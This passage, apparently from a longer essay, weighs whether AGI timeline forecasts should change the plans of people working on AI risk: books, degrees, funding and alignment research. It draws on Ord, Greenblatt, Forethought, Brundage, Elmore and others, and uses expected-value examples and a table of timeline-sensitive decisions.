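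Slow projects also have time to produce results if AI arrives late. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting planning, writing and publishing. He thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would have without that risk. He had previously thought there wasn't time for another book. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

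By this reasoning, a five-year book must be at least 1.25 times as valuable as work that pays off immediately. On Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, which had a median of 2030, the book would keep less than half its value and have to be more than twice as valuable as the alternative. An author whose book is 1.5 times as valuable should therefore write it if she believes Ord but not if she believes Kokotajlo. So the choice of distribution still matters, even when people plan with a broad one.

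### Why an unlikely date can deserve most of the work

In the leading reply to Ord's essay, Greenblatt agreed that distributions should be wide, but thought most people should still focus on short timelines because a given amount of work would change the outcome more if AI arrives soon. Few people are working on the problem now, and it is easier to choose useful projects for a world that still resembles today's. He also thought that early arrival is more dangerous and that people reason better about events that feel close.

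Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years. A year of work aimed at early arrival does 5 units of good if AI comes early and none if it comes late. A year of work aimed at late arrival does 1 unit if AI comes late and none if it comes early. The expected values are

$$0.2\times5=1.0\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.8\times1=0.8$$

Work aimed at early arrival is better even though late arrival is four times as likely. It would still be better unless the chance of early arrival fell below 17%.

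Greenblatt adds that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early. If the early-focused work in the example also does half a unit of good when AI comes late, its expected value rises to 1.4, and it remains the better choice until the chance of early arrival falls below 9%. An exact timeline therefore matters less when a project is useful in either case.

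In the interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he argued for a balanced portfolio. His position is compatible with Greenblatt's if returns diminish. If each doubling of the work aimed at a scenario adds the same benefit, a community should divide its effort in proportion to each scenario's probability times its leverage. In the example without transfer, 56% of the effort would go to early arrival and 44% to late arrival. Most people would then work on short timelines, as Greenblatt recommends, and many would still work on long ones.

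They may still disagree about what the community is doing now. Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk are already betting on early arrival, though he says the full portfolio is hard to know. One commenter thought these people were hedging badly, with too much effort on making AI safe and too little on delaying it. The commenter had also seen almost no research on how people could solve other problems, such as how to use AI's benefits, if AI came soon. Counting projects by their assumed arrival date would help settle this disagreement and wouldn't require a forecast.

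### Forethought's comparison of three dates

Greenblatt was most sympathetic to the counterargument that much of the work should go into improving the future, rather than just preventing disaster, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill examined this possibility in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough January 2026 research note from Forethought. They compared worlds in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

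Let *P* be the chance that humanity avoids a takeover by AI, and *V* the value of the future if it does. The expected value of the future is *PV*, and a small improvement changes it by

$$V\,\Delta P+P\,\Delta V$$

Reducing the risk of takeover (raising *P*) is therefore worth more when the future would otherwise go well, and improving the future (raising *V*) is worth more when humanity is likely to avoid takeover.

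Taylor and MacAskill each estimated *V* by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on humanity avoiding AI takeover and the failures in the rows above:

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war and engineered pandemics | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
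| Power going to people with good enough values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Those people reflecting well and making good bargains with others | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| Published value of the future | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

(Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16 rather than the published 0.14. The correction doesn't change which date comes first.)

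Taylor and MacAskill both gave the highest value to a transition in 2035. They thought an early, rapid transition would make it easier for a small group to seize power, while a late one would make it more likely that China or another authoritarian country would lead. MacAskill's values are much lower than Taylor's, but leverage depends on how the dates compare. The 2035 future is worth 1.3 times the 2027 one on Taylor's figures and 1.5 times on MacAskill's. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

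Forethought considers it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition. They probably have the most leverage if timelines fall towards the early end of a range from two to ten years. Funders should focus on the later end, because new projects can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in two years. More time also lets resources grow. If they grew at 10% to 25% a year, the rate Forethought reports for effective altruism's past growth, they would be two to six times larger in 2035 than in 2027. For people trying to improve the future if humanity avoids takeover, Forethought tentatively favours dates more than ten years away.

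This analysis is a good reason to doubt any claim that short timelines have higher leverage for everyone. Its numbers deserve much less weight. Taylor and MacAskill wrote that estimates made on a different day could easily have put 2027 first. They initially expected the longest timelines to have the most valuable futures, and changed their minds partly because of China's likely influence. They also discussed the question with each other, so their estimates aren't independent.

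### Timelines to the important decisions

*Timelines to what? A proposal*, a post on the blog Multiplier, recommends forecasting when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI's effects. Some of those decisions have probably been made already, and others, such as how to use AI's abilities, may come after AGI. A date for AGI can obscure these later decisions because it suggests a deadline after which nothing anyone does can help.

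The difference can be large. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by September 2028, yet he put only 15% of the importance of decisions before 2029. The author of the post weighted his distribution by leverage:

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
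| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Suppose a student could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy that would make her 40% more effective in each later year until the end of 2036. If she treats a median estimate of the end of 2033 as a deadline, she has seven years of work without the degree or five years at 1.4 times the effect with it, so the options tie. If she uses decision importance, skipping the degree scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and taking it scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. After the leverage weighting, skipping it scores 87 and taking it scores 61, because the degree would take up the years when her work matters most.

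If she ignores the leverage weights, the same figures imply that she should skip the degree once the share of importance before 2029 rises from 15% to just over 17%, with the extra taken from 2029 to 2036. Almost any timeline update could therefore change her decision. With the weights, she should skip the degree unless that share falls to 7%. To reject the degree, she only needs to believe that work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years, so her choice depends less on the exact dates than on whether the leverage argument is broadly right.

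The multipliers of 3 and 1/3 are the weakest part of the calculation. The author took them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal 2024 Coefficient Giving survey, and says they may be totally wrong. They at least make the assumption explicit, whereas "short timelines are higher leverage" could mean 1.1 times or ten times the leverage.

### Plans that hold for any date

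Some people think the discussion of timelines has already gone on too long. In 2025 Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued that people worried about AI had known enough to act for at least two years. She campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, which she thinks makes sense across a wide range of timelines. She also argued that a strategy that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile.

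Elmore had seen people abandon projects whose returns might peak in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with a worse project. They acted as if the world would end at the median date, ignoring both the good a project does along the way and the chance that AI comes later. Others told her that a doctorate was obviously out of the question, overlooking the useful work a doctoral student can do before graduating. Elmore and Ord criticise the same mistake, which a more accurate median wouldn't correct.

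One reply listed questions that do depend on dates: whether the current US administration will make the key decisions, whether the decision-makers will remember what anyone said in 2025, and when philanthropists should spend. Another commenter pointed out that someone who wants political influence should specialise in Republicans if the important events come before January 2029. After that, Democrats have roughly an even chance of holding the presidency.

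Timing can matter even for a pause. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI risk for many years, argued that campaigning too early might waste the chance of an agreement later, when it would matter most. Elmore answered that campaigning builds influence and that the public needs time to get used to the idea. On her view, campaigners should start now whatever the date, but on Shulman's they need to know when the decisive period will come.

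Brundage (2022), then working on policy at OpenAI, made a more general case in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*. Surveys and reports had already shown that AGI this century was plausible, and he thought further precision would add little. Over a reasonable range of dates, he argued, people should do much the same things, such as improving risk assessments, starting serious regulation and getting competent people into government. Brundage and his colleagues had correctly expected large improvements in language and image models between 2020 and 2022, but this hadn't helped them prepare much, because somebody still had to examine each system when it arrived and coordinate with other organisations.

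Shulman replied in the comments with examples about funding. If a project helps only when AGI arrives within ten years, a funder should pay twice as much for it if the probability of that doubles. Some such projects, like backing a preferred AI company, could absorb all of effective altruism's funds. Timelines also affect spending on other causes, since a technology that takes 30 years to develop loses more than half its value if the median for AGI is 20 years away. Brundage conceded that he would mention large spending decisions as a prominent exception if he rewrote the post.

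He had also said that he would change his mind if there were several cases of people sensibly changing their plans because of timeline research. 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving have since cited shorter timelines when changing their plans. But both were responding to the possibility that AGI would arrive within a decade or so, and most timeline researchers aim for much more precise estimates.

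The alignment researcher johnswentworth (2022) argued in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* that whether AGI is 10 or 30 years away rarely affects what a researcher should do this year, though it may greatly affect humanity's chances. He put the cut-off for research at about 18 months, the time he estimated researchers would need to build, test and deploy the best available safety idea. If AGI is further away than that, he argued, they should concentrate on understanding the problem better. For recruiting and training, he put the cut-off at about five years, because a talented newcomer may need three to five years of study before contributing much.

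Daniel Paleka objected that dates are closely related to what the first dangerous systems will look like. If AGI arrives within ten years, it will probably resemble current models, and research on how those models work inside is more likely to apply to it. johnswentworth agreed that the type of system matters, but thought researchers should study that question directly. Adam Jermyn replied that the date can affect the type of system. If the world lost the ability to make computer chips tomorrow, the delay would give researchers time to invent quite different methods. Another commenter warned that AI companies could also use a convincing account of which design will work first to decide what to build.

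*Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)* accepts most of his premises but rejects his conclusion, which has since become easier to reject. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected AI to match the best human researchers during 2027, which is inside the 18-month cut-off. An alignment researcher who believes them should be putting today's best safety ideas into practice, while one who accepts Ord's distribution, which gives only a 10% chance to the first three years, has much more reason to continue with basic research. The cut-offs, which were meant to show that timelines rarely matter, now imply that they matter a great deal to an alignment researcher who can't decide between these forecasts.

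Forecasts may also help persuade people who haven't thought about AGI to take it seriously. One of Elmore's critics said that research on timelines had brought the subject to the attention of governments. Elmore thought that forecasts made people panic and led them to quibble about dates, when they needed to hear what they could do. Persuading outsiders is a reason to publish clear evidence that AGI could come soon, but it gives someone who already takes that possibility seriously much less reason to find out whether the chance by 2050 is a third or two thirds.

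### Whether funders should pay for more forecasting

In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Abramovitch (2026) estimated that effective altruist funders had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Abramovitch, who had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, argued that so much money should have produced visible results by now, as spending on malaria nets and cage-free eggs has. He thought forecasting survived largely because the community enjoys it, including the feeling of having improved the world's understanding by moving a market from 57% to 53%.

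The total covers platforms, software, teaching and tournaments on every subject, so it is weak evidence about whether AGI forecasts are worth their cost. One commenter estimated that spending on forecasting within AI and related long-term causes is perhaps $10 million a year, and reached that figure only by including *AI 2027* and METR. That is about 0.5% of the $1.9 billion that AI safety funders expect to give this year. The forecasting would be worth its cost if it made the rest of the money about 0.5% more useful, which is well below the 3% gain that Cook's undecided funder got from one good forecaster. But this comparison concerns the average value of past work, and another platform that attracts the same forecasters could still add almost nothing.

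Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, defended forecasting in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* (2026). Rosenberg said the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. One public example is a call for proposals for better AI benchmarks, which the institute's 2022 tournament partly inspired. Forecasters in the tournament had predicted that AI would soon get top scores on most existing benchmarks, and found that those scores wouldn't settle their disagreements about AI's effects.

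Rosenberg also conceded that typical experts and superforecasters had been disappointingly inaccurate about AI progress, and that the field had far less influence than he had hoped. A commenter argued that influence can do harm. If superforecasters are wrong to put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1% or less, advice based on their views may have weakened companies' safety policies. Rosenberg replied that the institute's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree.

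A grantmaker and superforecaster at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, partly agreed with Abramovitch. The grantmaker knew of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%, and so saw little value in more precision. But people interviewed about a grant to a security think tank valued the process of forecasting more than the forecasts. The process made staff write precise questions, notice where they disagreed, and record their views in a form they could revise.

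Abramovitch suggested just asking three smart people. A researcher who studies forecasts of social science experiments replied that as few as five forecasts capture much of the benefit of a crowd, and that we know this only because people studied forecasting. Both could be right, since the finding also implies that only so many similar forecasts are worth collecting.

Coefficient Giving has closed its Forecasting Fund, which made $15.9 million of grants in 2025. One commenter expected its forecasting grants to now have to compete with other projects in each cause area. This competition seems a sensible test for timeline research, since a grantmaker who works on AI safety is well placed to say which decision a new estimate might change.

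### Whether the estimates count as evidence

Another objection is that people shouldn't base decisions on such estimates at all. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* argues that effective altruism promised to follow rigorous evidence, meaning studies that survive scrutiny and replication, and that arguments for short timelines fall well below this standard. It says some rely on a compelling story, such as *AI 2027*, and others on models with many adjustable assumptions, which it compares to the spreadsheets that rival politicians produce for and against a new railway. It also criticizes using evidence about one thing as evidence about another, as when people treat METR's results on software tasks as a forecast for all kinds of work.

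The longest reply accepted that the evidence was weak but denied that it had to pass a special test. The commenter argued that doing nothing is also a decision and needs as much justification as any other. Their example was a stock that will return anything from 0% to 10%, which is less certain than one that will return 1% to 2% but probably the better investment. They thought people should use all the evidence they have, give less weight to what is unreliable, and then compare the options.

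Giving less weight can mean a very large reduction. Another commenter suggested that if estimates for one cause are ten times as uncertain as for another, its apparent benefits should count for a hundredth as much. A standard formula explains where this comes from. If *τ* is the spread of true values among causes and *σ* is the typical error of an estimate, the estimate deserves a weight of

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

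When the error is much larger than the spread, multiplying the error by ten divides the weight by about a hundred. Anyone who picks the cause with the highest estimate without this correction will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. The reply agrees that advocates of AI safety often skip it.

However, discounting unreliable estimates of when AGI will arrive doesn't justify the objector in planning as though it were certainly far away. Discounting an estimate means moving back towards what one would have believed without it. Someone who rejects *AI 2027* and METR's trend still needs some probability that AGI arrives by 2036, and Davidson's prior, which uses hardly any evidence about what AI can do, gave 8%. Weak evidence is a reason for a broad distribution like Ord's.

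### Decisions that a plausible revision would reverse

The two sides often have different decisions in mind. The table sorts the main decisions by how much a timeline estimate would have to change to reverse them.

| Decision | What would reverse it | Could a plausible revision do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to take AI risk seriously at all | A very low chance of AGI this century | No |
| Whether to improve risk assessment and start regulating AI | Near certainty that AGI is many decades away | No |
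| How fast a large funder should spend | A change of well over ten percentage points between early and late estimates, on Cook's figures | Sometimes |
| Whether to deploy today's best safety ideas or do basic research | A serious chance of AGI within 18 months | Yes |
| Whether to train newcomers for three to five years | A serious chance of AGI within five years | Yes |
| Whether to write a book that takes five years to have an effect | A move from Ord's dates to Kokotajlo's, if the book is 1.25 to 2 times as good as other work | Yes |
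| Whether to take a two-year master's degree | A change of 2 percentage points before 2029, or 8 with the leverage weights | Yes, especially without the weights |
| Which American party to build influence with | A large shift in importance across January 2029 | Yes |

Brundage and Elmore mostly discuss the decisions in the first two rows, and they are right about those. The decisions that are sensitive to timeline estimates commit someone to a plan that pays off in two to five years, the period over which current forecasts differ most. For people making these decisions, the median is usually the wrong figure. The student needs to know how likely it is that important decisions will be made before 2029, and the author needs to know how likely it is that AI will arrive before the book has had its effect.

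Even then, the student could avoid relying heavily on the forecast. If the university lets her defer for a year, she can take the policy job now and decide again at the end of 2027, when she will know whether AI has begun to do the work of the best human researchers. She loses little by waiting if she later takes the degree, and she will be working during the year that matters most if the earliest forecasts are right.
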